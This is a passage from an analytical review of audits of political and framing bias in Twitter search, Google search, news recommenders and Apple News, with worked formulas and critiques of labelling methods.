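| Rank | Leaning | Mean so far | Weight in the output bias |
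|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.00 | 52% |
| 2 | +1 | 1.00 | 27% |
| 3 | −1 | .33 | 15% |
| 4 | −1 | .00 | 6% |

The input bias is 0 and the output bias is (1 + 1 + .33 + 0) / 4 = .58, so the ranking bias is also .58. A plain average of the four results would be 0 and would not reflect their order.

The weights reasonably assume that users pay more attention to higher results. On a page of 20 results, the first gets 18% of the weight and the top five get 58%. Some result has to come first, so a single page can look biased even when nothing is wrong. If the four tweets alternated between the parties, starting with a Democratic one, the output bias would still be .33. Kulshrestha and colleagues therefore averaged over many pages.

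The researchers used 25 queries: the names of 17 presidential candidates (three Democrats and 14 Republicans) and eight phrases for the primary debates, such as "dem debate" and #gopdebate. From 14 to 21 December 2015, a week with one debate in each party, they saved the top 20 results for each query every ten minutes without logging in. This produced 1,152 result pages per query, but the pages are far from independent, since the average tweet appeared on about 16 of them. For the input to the search ranking, they collected more than 8.2 million tweets containing the same terms.

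### Labelling a tweet by its author

A tweet then had at most 140 characters, which the researchers thought too short to judge reliably, so they gave each tweet the leaning of its author. The method had four steps:

1. Find accounts that other users had filed in Twitter Lists about Democrats (865 accounts) or Republicans (1,348).
2. Infer each account's interests from the accounts it follows, and average them into a typical Democratic and a typical Republican profile.
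3. Score an author by similarity to the Democratic profile minus similarity to the Republican one, rescaled to run from −1 to +1.
4. Call scores above .03 Democratic, scores below −.03 Republican, and the rest neutral.

Crowd workers judged the politics of 200 people who had retweeted the parties' accounts. The method agreed with the workers on 84% of the people they considered Republican and 83% of those they considered Democratic, but only 45% of those in between. The researchers chose the .03 cut-off because it worked best on these same people, which inflates these agreement figures a little. The method was right for 98% of Republican senators and 86% of Democratic ones. Among ordinary users who stated their politics in their profiles, it was right for 83% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats.

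That is good accuracy for authors, but the tweet matters more to someone searching. Other crowd workers judged 881 search results without seeing who had written them. When a tweet was strongly partisan, the author's label matched it at least three quarters of the time. The label was less reliable for mild tweets. Of the roughly 49 tweets that the workers found neutral, 71% came from authors labelled Democratic.

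The 881 tweets were almost evenly split by content, with 46% leaning Republican at least slightly and 48% leaning Democratic. When classified by author, about 34% were Republican and 53% Democratic. A page can therefore have a clearly Democratic output bias even if the content of its tweets is balanced. Some of the authors classified as Democratic were surely Democrats posting plain facts. But the profiles also included non-political interests, and counted sports towards Republican and technology and entertainment towards Democratic, so the method may have labelled some neutral reporters Democratic because they follow technology accounts.

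### What the ranking changed

| Query | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | .03 | .21 | .18 |
| Bernie Sanders | .55 | .71 | .16 |
| *Average, 3 Democrats* | .38 | .52 | .14 |
| Donald Trump | .19 | .29 | .10 |
| Ted Cruz | −.11 | −.48 | −.37 |
| Jeb Bush | .09 | −.31 | −.40 |
| Lindsey Graham | .07 | −.45 | −.52 |
| *Average, 14 Republicans* | .07 | −.11 | −.18 |

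Most of the slant in the results for Sanders was already in the supply. For Bush and Graham, the supply leaned slightly Democratic, but the ranking made the results lean Republican. On average, the ranking moved results towards the candidate's own party, as it did for all three Democrats and ten of the 14 Republicans.

A ranking can produce this bias without any political rule in Twitter's code. When Kulshrestha and colleagues ranked the tweets by number of retweets alone, the ranking bias was similar for most queries, including −.46 for Bush and −.45 for Graham. Popular tweets about these two came mostly from Republican-leaning users, presumably including the candidates and their supporters.

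Trump was one of the four exceptions. The supply of tweets about him leaned Democratic, and the ranking pushed the results slightly further that way. The Democratic-leaning tweets about Trump that the paper prints criticise or mock him, so a Democratic score means something different for him than for Clinton. The researchers conclude that Twitter's ranking helped Clinton and hurt Trump. That may be true, but .10 and .18 are small enough that labelling errors could matter. If the top results contained more tweets by journalists than the full stream did, and the method tended to label journalists as Democrats, the measured ranking bias would be too Democratic for both candidates. An error in that direction can't explain the large Republican shifts for Bush and Graham.

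The wording of a query also mattered. "Republican debate" and "rep debate" referred to the same event, but the ranking made the results for the first more Democratic (from .27 to .53) and those for the second less Democratic (from .40 to .31).

Nobody can easily check whether these results still hold, because MPI-SWS's *Search-Political-Bias-of-Users*, the team's public tool for inferring a user's leaning, stopped working after Twitter restricted free data collection in 2023. The measurements cover one week, and Twitter has since changed its owner, its ranking and probably its mix of users. The formulas are still useful, and *Search bias quantification* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to web search, where the input is much harder to get because outsiders can't list every relevant page that Google could have returned.

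### What Google users saw and what they chose

Kulshrestha and colleagues had no data on what real people search for or click. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, collected exactly that, in a study that *Nature* published in 2023. Around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, they asked survey participants to install a browser extension that saved the first page of results for each Google search and recorded the websites they visited. This gave three measurements for each person:

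- **exposure**, the links that Google displayed;
- **follows**, the links the person opened from a results page;
- **overall engagement**, all the websites the person visited, however they got there.

If users were shown partisan results but did not follow them, that would suggest they ignore such results. A filter bubble, in which the algorithm feeds people what they already agree with, should already appear in the exposure data.

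The researchers scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans), the reverse of the scale for tweets. They weighted exposure by rank, using the same formula as for output bias. The partisan gap is the average score for strong Republicans minus the average for strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People with saved results | 275 | 459 |
| Searches | 102,114 | 226,035 |
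| News links shown | 215,699 | 586,803 |
| News links followed | 22,946 | 13,088 |
| Partisan gap in results shown | .06 | .04 |
| Partisan gap in news visited | .19 | .13 |

The .06 gap in exposure is about half the distance between CNN (−.12) and the *Wall Street Journal* (.01). The gap in what people visited was about three times as large. When the researchers controlled for the words people had typed, they found that the exposure gap came largely from the participants' own queries. *New research pushes back against charge* (Stening, 2023) reports that the results people followed were more consistently related to their politics than the results they saw. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told Stening that the group had looked for strong partisan personalisation on Google since 2013 and had never found it.

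Unreliable sites, identified from two published lists, made up 2.1% of the news shown to the average participant in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020. In the browser histories, they made up 3.0% and 1.9% of the news visited. The 2020 difference is smaller in a log of participants' active browser tabs, which puts the share visited at 1.0%. There is even less data on follows, with only 195 clicks on unreliable sites in the whole 2020 wave.

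The gap in overall engagement includes visits that didn't involve choosing from Google's results, such as when someone types in a newspaper's address. Follows are a fairer test of choice, but they also depend on the ranking. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports that rank influenced which news people selected more than familiarity with the outlet did. It also found that outlets had a more politically mixed audience among visitors who came through Google than among other visitors, which fits the small gap in exposure.

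The participants were also an unusual subset of the people surveyed. Only 11.5% of those surveyed in 2018 and 0.4% of those surveyed in 2020 installed the extension and returned data. The extension covered only desktop computers.

### Scoring a domain by its audience

The site scores come from Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, who matched Twitter accounts to US voter registrations. For each domain,

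score = (*R* − *D*) / (*R* + *D*),

where *R* is how often the panel's Republicans shared it, relative to their number, and *D* is the same for Democrats. The adjustment for numbers matters a lot. The *Wall Street Journal* had 43,926 shares by Democrats and 20,504 by Republicans but scored .01, because the panel apparently had about 2.2 Democrats for every Republican. Zero therefore means that the two parties shared a site at equal rates, and the site may still be slanted.

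These scores measure who shares an outlet's links, whereas editors' outlet ratings depend on someone's reading of the coverage. The scores therefore don't directly measure a story's slant. Everything on the Fox News site scores .61, including a hurricane forecast. People also share articles to denounce them. If Republicans read a newspaper's conservative columnists while Democrats read its liberal ones, both get the same score for their visits, so the true gaps in exposure and engagement could be larger than the measured ones.

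The scores are based on what Republicans and Democrats share, so one would expect Republicans to visit sites with Republican scores. The informative finding is that Google's results differed much less between the two groups.

Only 2,584 of the 11,902 news domains in the study had a score, although these probably include most of the popular ones. The scores correlate closely (.96) with an earlier set based on Facebook users, but both sets have the same basic limitation.

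A small gap between users doesn't show that Google's ranking is balanced. Suppose the relevant pages for a query average 0 and Google shows everyone the same list, averaging −.15. The gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats would be zero, but the ranking would favour sites that Democrats share. Robertson and colleagues had no measure of supply that could reveal this. Kulshrestha and colleagues could have detected it on Twitter, but their design would have missed a user who saw a balanced page and clicked only on links from one side. To cover both cases, an auditor would need the available pages, the results real people saw and their clicks, all for the same queries.

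There is some evidence that a result's rank on Google is related to its slant. *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, a 2018 study that recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration, reports that results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top. A plain average would therefore place the same search pages further left than a rank-weighted average. It is hard to tell why the slant varied with rank without knowing which pages Google could have shown.

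### Audits of the 2023 and 2024 elections

*Search engines in polarized media environment*, the 2025 audit of Google and Bing, supports the older finding that the query matters more than the user's location. Its automated agents collected 305,901 results before and just after the 2024 US election. The difference in sources between Democratic and Republican queries varied by only a few percentage points between states. But right-leaning outlets were about ten points more common for queries such as "donald trump" than for those such as "kamala harris". This conflicts with the audit of three news search engines, where adding "Trump on" to an issue brought up more left-leaning outlets. Both results may be right, because one audit used a name alone and the other used a name plus an issue.

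About half of the news outlets in the Google and Bing results leaned left, and between 15% and 35% leaned right. The audit had no supply baseline, so this split could reflect which outlets publish most about elections. The results also came from only a dozen queries, which up to 120 agents entered at once, so their large number is weaker evidence than it appears. Google's block of news stories was much less stable than its ordinary results. On 3 November, left-leaning outlets were 13.5 points more common in that block for Democratic queries than for Republican ones, and a day later they were 17.8 points less common.

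Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, came closer to measuring supply. In the week before the June 2024 European Parliament election, they sent neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five countries. GPT-4o identified the parties and politicians in the headlines and web addresses, and people checked all of its labels for the European data. The researchers then compared each political family's share of the mentions with three baselines. On Google, the radical right exceeded

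- its share of seats in the previous parliament by 32 points;
- its share of seats in poll projections by 30 points;
- its share of mentions in popular news outlets by 17 points.

Of these, news coverage comes closest to an input bias. Using it instead of polls as the baseline removes more than 40% of the apparent skew, because journalists already covered the radical right far out of proportion to its support.

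The remaining 17 points are the best evidence here that Google itself had an effect, but they aren't a clean measure of ranking bias. The news baseline covered two months, while the searches covered only the last week, so a late burst of stories about the radical right would look like a preference in the ranking. The audit also used only six search terms in Europe, and it counted a headline attacking a party the same as one praising it. Google's results in Germany and Austria didn't follow the general pattern.

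Before the US election, 83% of the issues mentioned in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, the figure was 62%. Because most voters care about the economy, many readers would think that counting it as a Republican issue overstates the skew.

These findings may be compatible with the left-leaning results in the other 2024 audit, because the two audits counted different things. An auditor who labels outlets would count a *New York Times* story about Trump's immigration policy as left-leaning, while one who labels politicians or issues would count it as Republican. Damião and colleagues acknowledge that many of the mentions they counted may come from left-leaning sources.

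Neither 2024 audit followed real users, so neither directly tested the main result of Robertson and colleagues, that people choose more partisan news than Google shows them. Robertson and colleagues' evidence against strong partisan personalisation still looks sound, but it doesn't rule out a skew that every user sees, and the European results give some reason to suspect one.

Search results can also be skewed by gender. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2025) audited searches for candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal election. Google's text results prioritized news media, but less so for women candidates. Its image results disproportionately showed women with stereotypically pleasant emotions, particularly candidates on the right. Such gaps can come partly from supply, if newspapers write less about women or photographers prefer to show them smiling.

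### Search suggestions

If people's queries explain most of the differences in what they see, the suggestions they get while typing should be audited too. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, collected Google's suggestions for 55 German politicians in February 2022. Google shows at most ten suggestions at a time, which is too few to reveal a pattern, so Haak and Schaer added each letter of the alphabet to a politician's name and collected the new suggestions. They then entered those suggestions as queries and continued to a depth of eight levels. This produced 21,407 suggestions, or 8,899 different ones after they removed the names.

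They sorted the suggestions by meaning into three groups: politics, places and personal matters. Women's names apparently led to slightly more political suggestions and fewer about places, with no detectable difference in personal ones. The Christian Social Union was the only party with a significant difference, at p = .049. With several parties and outcomes tested, one such result could easily arise by chance.

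This audit found little sign of partisan skew in suggestions, but it covers one country and two days. It also measured topics, which wouldn't show whether the political suggestions were flattering or hostile. The audits of the 2024 elections sent complete queries, so they didn't test autocomplete. Some of the differences that Robertson and colleagues attribute to users' queries could begin with Google's suggestions. Testing this would require recording what people typed, what Google suggested and which suggestions they accepted.

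## Frames in French headlines and in what news recommenders select

A feed can be full of charged headlines because its algorithm favours them or because publishers write a lot of them. Telling these causes apart requires a count of the frames in the headlines publishers produce. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, September 2026) provides this count for French news, covering 902,111 headlines that 25 outlets published between 2022 and 2025 in their politics, economy and society sections. It audits publishers, not an algorithm, so its results describe the headlines available to a search engine or news app.

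### Wording and selection

Entman's definition of framing has two parts, selection and salience. Sobhy separates them and measures salience by a headline's wording. "Migrants are invading" and "Migrants are arriving" can report the same event, but the first presents it as a threat. An outlet can also frame migrants through selection, by mostly picking crime stories about them, even if it words every headline neutrally.

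For wording, Sobhy's models look for four main devices:

- **loaded vocabulary:** emotional or evaluative words that a neutral paraphrase could replace;
- **blame attribution:** wording that makes someone responsible for a bad outcome;
- **threat framing:** wording that presents a person, group or event as a danger;
- **rhetorical question:** a headline in the form of a question.

A fifth device, us-versus-them wording, is only a supplementary indicator because its labels are less reliable. For selection, each headline gets one of ten story forms, such as policy, crime or elections, and a yes-or-no label for highly charged events. The story form depends on what happened rather than on the subject, so a headline about stricter checks on migrants' marriages is labelled policy, while one about four people charged after a migrant shipwreck is labelled crime.

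At least one of the four main devices appears in 34.6% of the headlines, and 31.3% report highly charged events. These shares vary widely between outlets. They are 7.2% and 4.6% at the regional daily *Ouest-France*, and 72.6% and 82.1% at Fdesouche, a far-right aggregator.

Sobhy also calculates how far each outlet's mix of devices and mix of story forms are from the overall average. Outlets that are unusual in one tend to be unusual in the other (a correlation of .74). Exceptions include the broadcaster TF1 Info, which has a fairly ordinary mix of story forms but an unusual mix of devices, and the Sunday paper *JDD*, which shows the opposite pattern.

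The TF1 Info result depends heavily on question marks. Without rhetorical questions, the outlet's distance from the average wording falls from .029 to about .010, and the correlation across outlets falls to .56. Both the people and the models labelled nearly every headline containing a question mark as a rhetorical question, even purely informational ones, so the result may only reflect how many of TF1 Info's headlines are questions.

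### Models trained on other models' labels

Three language models labelled 10,000 headlines, and Sobhy took the majority answer as correct for each device. Sobhy then trained smaller models on about 7,000 of these headlines and used them to label the whole corpus. The smaller models' F1 scores therefore measure agreement with the three larger models rather than with people. To check the larger models, two independent coders labelled 499 headlines without seeing the models' answers.

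| Device | F1 against the models' majority | Kappa, two people | Kappa, a model and a person | Kappa, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded vocabulary | .76 | .54 | .47 | .65 |
| Blame attribution | .67 | .60 | .51 | .52 |
| Threat framing | .75 | .61 | .49 | .62 |
| Rhetorical question | .90 | .89 | .81 | .81 |
| Us versus them | .63 | .51 | .44 | .51 |

The smaller models' F1 was .80 for highly charged events, and their macro-F1 was .73 for story forms.

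On loaded vocabulary and threats, the three language models agreed with each other more than with the human coders. They probably share some errors, which a majority vote can't remove. They also applied labels too often. For threats, their majority vote had a recall of .86 against the coders' labels but a precision of .42, so it flagged about twice as many headlines as the coders did. In a second sample of 350 headlines, it flagged about one and a half times as many. Some of the excess may come from the strict human standard, since with two coders, both had to apply a label for it to count.

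The paper's main agreement figures look better, with kappas from .61 to .87 for the four main devices. But those figures leave out the headlines on which the two coders disagreed, as Poudel and Weninger's did. In another of the paper's comparisons, on the same 499 headlines, the models' majority has a kappa of .38 for blame and .40 for rhetorical questions, against .72 and .87 in the main one. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

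The shares also depend on how confident a model must be before its label counts. Sobhy set a separate cut-off for each device to limit false alarms. With the usual cut-off of .5, the share of headlines with at least one device would have been 41.5% instead of 34.6%. The choice of cut-off also affects the gap between *Ouest-France* and the conservative weekly *Valeurs actuelles*, which was 51.5 points with the usual cut-off and 44.8 with Sobhy's. The order of the outlets hardly changed, so comparisons between outlets seem more reliable than the shares themselves, which Sobhy treats as upper bounds.

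### Headlines that mention a group

To study how headlines represent social and political groups, Sobhy compiled a lexicon of 219 French terms for 12 groups: migrants, Muslims, Jews, women, seniors, workers, farmers, unions, the police, the far right, and the parties National Rally (RN) and France Unbowed (LFI). The lexicon, which detects only explicit mentions, matched 134,046 headlines, or 14.9% of the corpus.

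The table shows the share of each group's headlines that use at least one device. The expected share is what the group would have if its headlines used devices as often as other headlines from the same year with the same story form.

| Group mentioned | Headlines | With a device | Expected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 4,646 | 78.7% | 49.6% | +29.1 |
| Far right | 3,981 | 77.7% | 50.0% | +27.7 |
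| Muslims | 4,720 | 66.4% | 46.6% | +19.8 |
| Migrants | 9,606 | 58.4% | 40.7% | +17.7 |
| Police | 14,313 | 57.6% | 46.5% | +11.1 |
| Workers | 15,456 | 39.8% | 52.8% | −13.0 |
| Seniors | 21,987 | 32.1% | 34.6% | −2.5 |

These figures don't measure hostility. Many of the headlines about Jews report antisemitism or the war in Gaza. One quotes the politician François Bayrou calling antisemitism a "deranged and murderous beast", which counts as loaded vocabulary even though he is defending Jews. The differences also don't prove that editors choose stronger words for some groups, because the expected share corrects only roughly for how serious the events were. "Crime", for example, covers both a stolen bicycle and a terrorist attack.

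The lexicon also makes errors. In tests, only about 70% of the headlines it matched to Jews were correct matches. If the other 30% had the average rate of 34.6%, the correct matches would need a rate of 98% to produce the reported 78.7%. That is hardly plausible, so the false matches probably have an above-average rate too, perhaps because some are about Israel.

The share of headlines with a device rose from 31.7% in 2022 to 38.1% in 2025. Sobhy attributes 4.9 of the 6.3 points to stronger wording within the same story forms, and argues that drift can't explain the rise because one classifier labelled every year. But a fixed classifier can make more errors on some years' news than on others, as Perspective did with some comments. The increase remained after excluding the first months of the Gaza war and the 2024 French election, which makes a purely artificial rise less likely.

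### From publishers to algorithms

Suppose a news app shows French readers 1,000 headlines about migrants, and 58% of them contain a device. A random draw from the available headlines about migrants would give about the same result, since 58.4% of those contain one. The app's share is more than 23 points above the 34.6% average for all headlines, but that gap reflects the topic and isn't evidence that the app selects for charged wording.

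The baseline also depends on which outlets are included. Fdesouche published 27% of the headlines about migrants in the corpus, and leaving it out lowers the rate for migrants from 58.4% to 48.1%. If the app doesn't carry Fdesouche, the right baseline is 48.1% and the app does have a skew of about ten points. Leaving out Fdesouche changes the rates for Jews and the far right by at most half a point.

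Sobhy has released the predicted labels for all 902,111 headlines, but not the trained models, so an auditor can't use the same classifier on new headlines from a feed. The auditor could train a substitute on the 10,000 labelled headlines, but would then have to relabel the supply of headlines with it too. Otherwise, a difference between the two classifiers could be mistaken for a skew in the feed.

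### Repeated frames in reading histories

*The Framing Loop* (Reiter-Haas and Lex, 2024) examines whether people keep reading news stories with the same frame. It uses the smaller version of MIND, a public Microsoft News dataset that records what readers saw and clicked. This version covers 50,000 users and 51,282 articles. A language model labelled each title with the most likely of the 15 categories in the Media Frames Corpus. The model had no training on frame labels, the titles averaged 11 words, and the paper reports no check against human labels. In one real reading history shown in the paper, the first three stories, two about sport and one about television, are all labelled "economic".

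Their simplest measure is the fraction of neighbouring stories in a history that have the same label. A reader whose six stories have the frames *a, b, a, b, b, c* has one repeat in five pairs, or .20. A second measure takes the average distance from a label to its next appearance and inverts it, so that 1 means the label never changes. (For these six stories the formula gives .60, although the paper prints .50.)

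On average, 19% of neighbouring stories in a reader's history had the same media frame. The figure rose to 30% when Reiter-Haas and Lex split each history by category, so that sports stories, for example, followed only sports stories. They conclude that readers who stick to one kind of content keep seeing the same frames.

That is true of the labels, but it may be weak evidence about the readers. If the model gives most sports stories the same frame label, anyone who reads two in a row will probably see the same label twice. Testing whether readers prefer familiar frames would require comparing the stories they read with the others available in the same category.

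Reiter-Haas and Lex also suggest that the recommender might cause some of the repetition. The average repeat rate was 19.1% for the histories alone and 19.6% when they added a story the system had shown to the end of a history. But the average sequence length also rose from 19 to 37, which one extra story can't explain. Readers with many logged stories appear once in the first average and many times in the second, so the half-point difference may come from counting heavy readers more often.

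### Calibration, representation and activation

Reiter-Haas and Lex measured repetition but didn't change the recommendations. Researchers who do change them usually score the result with metrics from Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, who wanted measures of diversity that reflect what news is for in a democracy. Three of their five metrics matter here:

- **Calibration** compares the recommendations with what the user has read before, for example by topic. Zero means a perfect match.
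- **Representation** compares the opinions in the recommendations with those in the pool of available articles, or with another target.
- **Activation** compares how emotional the recommended articles are with how emotional the pool is.

The first two compare distributions. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, do this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can also give more weight to stories near the top of the list. If *p* is a frame's share in the pool, *q* is its share in the recommendations and *m* is the average of the two, then

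divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*),

where each sum runs over all the frames. The result is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that share no frame.

| Frame | Pool (*p*) | Recommended (*q*) | Average (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Economic | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Human interest | 20% | 10% | 15% |

The first sum is .030 and the second is .033, so the divergence is about .03 bits. An auditor can't tell from this number that conflict gained 20 points, and it would be the same if the pool and the recommendations were swapped, so the auditor also needs to report the skew of each frame.

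The score also depends on what the recommendations are compared with. If the recommender is meant to reflect public debate, its recommendations should match the pool, and they score .03. If it is meant to give every view equal space, the same recommendations should be compared with three equal shares, and they score .11. A recommender meant to amplify neglected views would invert the pool's shares. *RADio* warns that a high score means high divergence, which isn't necessarily better.

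Short lists diverge from the pool by chance. Ten stories drawn at random from the pool in the table have an average divergence of about .045 bits, so a list of seven conflict stories, two economic stories and one human-interest story is closer to the pool than a typical random list. Chance has an even larger effect with 15 frames than with three. Auditors who average a score over many short lists should therefore compare it with the score of random lists of the same length.

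The original 2020 formula for Activation gives a signed score. It takes the average strength of sentiment, positive or negative, in the recommendations, subtracts the average for the pool and halves the result. Averages of .6 and .4 give +.1, so the recommendations are more emotional than the pool. The divergence version has no sign, so a recommender that picks unusually calm stories can score as high as one that picks unusually angry ones.

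### Re-ranking by frame

Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, built a recommender with an adjustable preference for new or familiar frames. A classifier trained on the Media Frames Corpus first gives each article one main frame. A language model then learns from these labels to represent articles so that those with the same frame are close together. The recommender ranks each candidate story by

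score = similarity in content to the user's history + λ × similarity in frame to the user's history.

A positive λ moves stories with familiar frames up the ranking, and a negative λ moves up those with new frames. Suppose story A scores 1.0 for content and 1.5 for frame similarity, and story B scores 0.8 and −0.5. A ranks first when λ is 0, but at −0.4 B ranks first because its total rises to 1.0 while A's falls to 0.4.

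Dattawad and colleagues tested this on logs from a Brazilian news portal owned by Globo (65,305 articles) and from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet* (20,738 articles). They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the system ranks a story the user clicked above one the user didn't (50% for random ranking).

| Data | λ | AUC | Calibration (frames) | Representation (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
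| Brazil | −1.0 | 66.8% | .78 | .50 |
| | −0.4 | 75.2% | .76 | .49 |
| | 0 | 78.1% | .69 | .45 |
| | +1.0 | 73.1% | .64 | .44 |
| Denmark | −1.0 | 56.3% | .65 | .71 |
| | −0.4 | 59.6% | .67 | .73 |
| | 0 | 61.4% | .63 | .71 |
| | +1.0 | 60.5% | .66 | .74 |

The control works as intended in Brazil, where negative values of λ move recommendations away from frames the reader already knows. At λ = −1, Brazilian readers saw an average of 1.8 frames that weren't in their history. The Danish average was 0.2, partly because those readers had already seen about 12 of the 15 frames. The Danish representation score is highest at λ = +1, which favours familiar frames, so a high score there can't mean that the diversification succeeded. Activation hardly changed in either country.

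The paper reports that accuracy fell by one or two points of AUC for Denmark and more than 11 for Brazil, but these figures come from different settings. With λ at −.4, AUC fell by about 1.9 points for Denmark and 2.9 for Brazil, and with λ at −1 it fell by 5.1 and 11.3. A mild preference for new frames therefore reduced accuracy fairly little in both countries. AUC here measures how well the system predicts past clicks, and readers might respond differently to a changed list.

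Changing the mix of frames in the recommendations also changed the mix of subjects. At −1 in Denmark, calibration by news category rose by .04, more than the .025 rise for frames. Someone who follows politics may therefore get a story about sport instead of another angle on politics. Dattawad and colleagues propose varying the frame while keeping the category fixed, which would better test whether a recommender can broaden coverage of one issue.

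### When the same classifier steers and scores

The classifier had an F1 of .68 on American articles and .48 on 300 Portuguese ones, and the paper reports no test on Danish. It did especially badly in Portuguese on morality, fairness and quality of life. It labelled 33% of the Danish *Ekstra Bladet* articles as morality and 17% as fairness, so about half of them have labels from two of its weakest categories in Portuguese. In Brazil it gave fewer than 1% of articles the political frame, although the portal filed 4% under politics.

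The same labels are used to train the part of the recommender that varies the frames and to measure whether the frames varied. If the classifier mislabels economic stories as moral ones, the recommender will offer them to a reader of economic news as something new. The metric will also count them as new, which can make a small change look large.

Suppose 5% of the stories in a pool have a morality frame. A classifier with a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of .90 labels 13.5% of the pool as morality, and only about 30% of those labels are right. A recommender then fills half of each list with stories labeled morality.

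| Share of morality stories | Pool | Recommendations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the classifier | 13.5% | 50% | +36.5 points |
| In reality | 5% | about 15% | about +10 points |

Dattawad and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the frame labels may distort their scores. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warned in 2020 that measuring representation depends on identifying opinions correctly and not systematically missing one kind. *D-RDW* (2025), which also uses *Ekstra Bladet* logs, measures representation by political party instead of frame. A party's name is easier to recognise than a frame, though it doesn't reveal the article's stance.

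The same problem affects *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), in which Hardy, Padó and colleagues label MIND articles by sentiment, political leaning and frame and treat the classifiers' output as ground truth. Their system predicts what kind of article a user would read next, reverses some of those features at random and retrieves articles that match the altered description. They argue that it is robust to labelling noise because it groups similar articles and learns from several features at once. That may smooth out random errors, but it won't remove consistent ones. If the classifier labels every story about a player's transfer as economic, for example, those stories will end up in the same group.

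A second classifier might share the first one's errors, so human labels are a safer way to score the recommendations. In the morality example, people could label 200 random stories from the pool and 200 from the recommendations. The margin of error on the change would be about six points, small enough to detect the real increase of ten points and rule out the reported 36.5.

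## Apple News: counting outlets by political label

An auditor who labels outlets instead of stories can use an existing list of ratings and doesn't need a classifier. In 2026, a count of this kind led the head of a US federal agency to warn Apple that its news app might be breaking the law. Anyone with an iPhone could roughly repeat the count, and other raters have found a similar pattern. Most of the disagreement is about what the results imply.

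### Editors and an algorithm in one app

In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) studied two sections of Apple News, which then had about 85 million monthly users. Apple's editors picked the five Top Stories from 100 to 200 pitches a day. An algorithm picked the six Trending Stories (four on small screens).

The researchers first checked whether all users saw the same Trending Stories. They ran two simulated iPhones, keeping one's location at Apple's headquarters and moving the other's through the 50 state capitals. The lists matched in every capital in both runs. They then paid crowd workers $4 each to open the app on the hour and send a screenshot, and compared 83 of these screenshots with the list on a simulator that had no user history. They measured overlap as the number of shared headlines divided by the length of the shorter list, so a phone showing only four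 stories could still score the maximum of 1.

The average was .97. Nine screenshots contained one headline that the simulator didn't show, but all nine headlines had been on the simulator's list just before its latest update. The phones were apparently a little behind the simulator, and there was no sign of personalisation. That justifies using one device to audit Trending Stories, at least as the section worked in 2019. Bandy and Diakopoulos didn't run this test on Top Stories, because the editors were known to choose one list for the whole country.

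They then collected both sections for 62 days in the spring of 2019.

| | Trending Stories (algorithm) | Top Stories (editors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 3,144 | 1,268 |
| Average time on display | 2.9 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Different sources | 83 | 87 |
| Share of the most common source | 16.1% | 9.8% |
| Share of the top three sources | 45.2% | 23.7% |
| Share of the top ten sources | 74.8% | 55.7% |
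| Evenness (1 = all sources equally common) | .69 | .78 |

The editors spread their choices more evenly than the algorithm did. They also chose more policy and foreign news, while the algorithm chose more celebrity news. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's name appeared in 12 Trending headlines and no Top Stories headlines.

None of these measures shows whether a section is politically balanced. A section that drew equally on 87 left-leaning outlets would score a perfect 1 for evenness. The study also has no baseline for the supply of stories, so CNN's 16.1% share of Trending Stories could mean that the algorithm favoured CNN or just that many people were reading it.

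Google's results were concentrated too. For *The Media Coverage of the 2020 US Presidential Election Candidates* (Kawakami, Umarova and Mustafaraj, 2020), a program searched Google for the names of 30 candidates several times a day throughout 2019 and saved the "Top stories" panel. It collected 79,903 different story URLs from 2,168 sources. Eight sources supplied about a third of the stories, and 741 appeared only once.

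Three of those eight (Fox News, the *Washington Examiner* and the *New York Post*) had Republican-leaning audiences, according to the sharing-based scores described earlier. Together they supplied 8,106 stories, or 10% of the total. An automated panel could therefore find plenty of usable stories from such outlets, although answering queries about candidates is a narrower task than filling a general front page. Kawakami and colleagues note that explaining why Google favored some outlets would require knowing how much each outlet had published.

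### The count and the letter

The Media Research Center (MRC) is a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as liberal bias in the media. In January 2026, its researchers recorded 20 Apple News stories each morning and labeled each story using its outlet's political rating from AllSides, a media ratings company. According to Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*, 440 of the 620 stories came from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist ones and none from right-leaning ones. The *Washington Post* had 72 stories, and the Associated Press and the *Wall Street Journal* had 54 each. The White House later misreported the result on its website, counting all 620 stories as left-leaning.

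On 11 February Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. The FTC quotes his warning that promoting or suppressing articles because of their perceived viewpoint may break the FTC Act if it

1. is inconsistent with the company's terms of service;
2. goes against consumers' reasonable expectations, so that failing to disclose the favouritism is a material omission; or
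3. causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

MRC's later counts come from NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026) and *Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March* (2026), and from Moon's *60 to 1* (2026). NewsBusters is MRC's own website.

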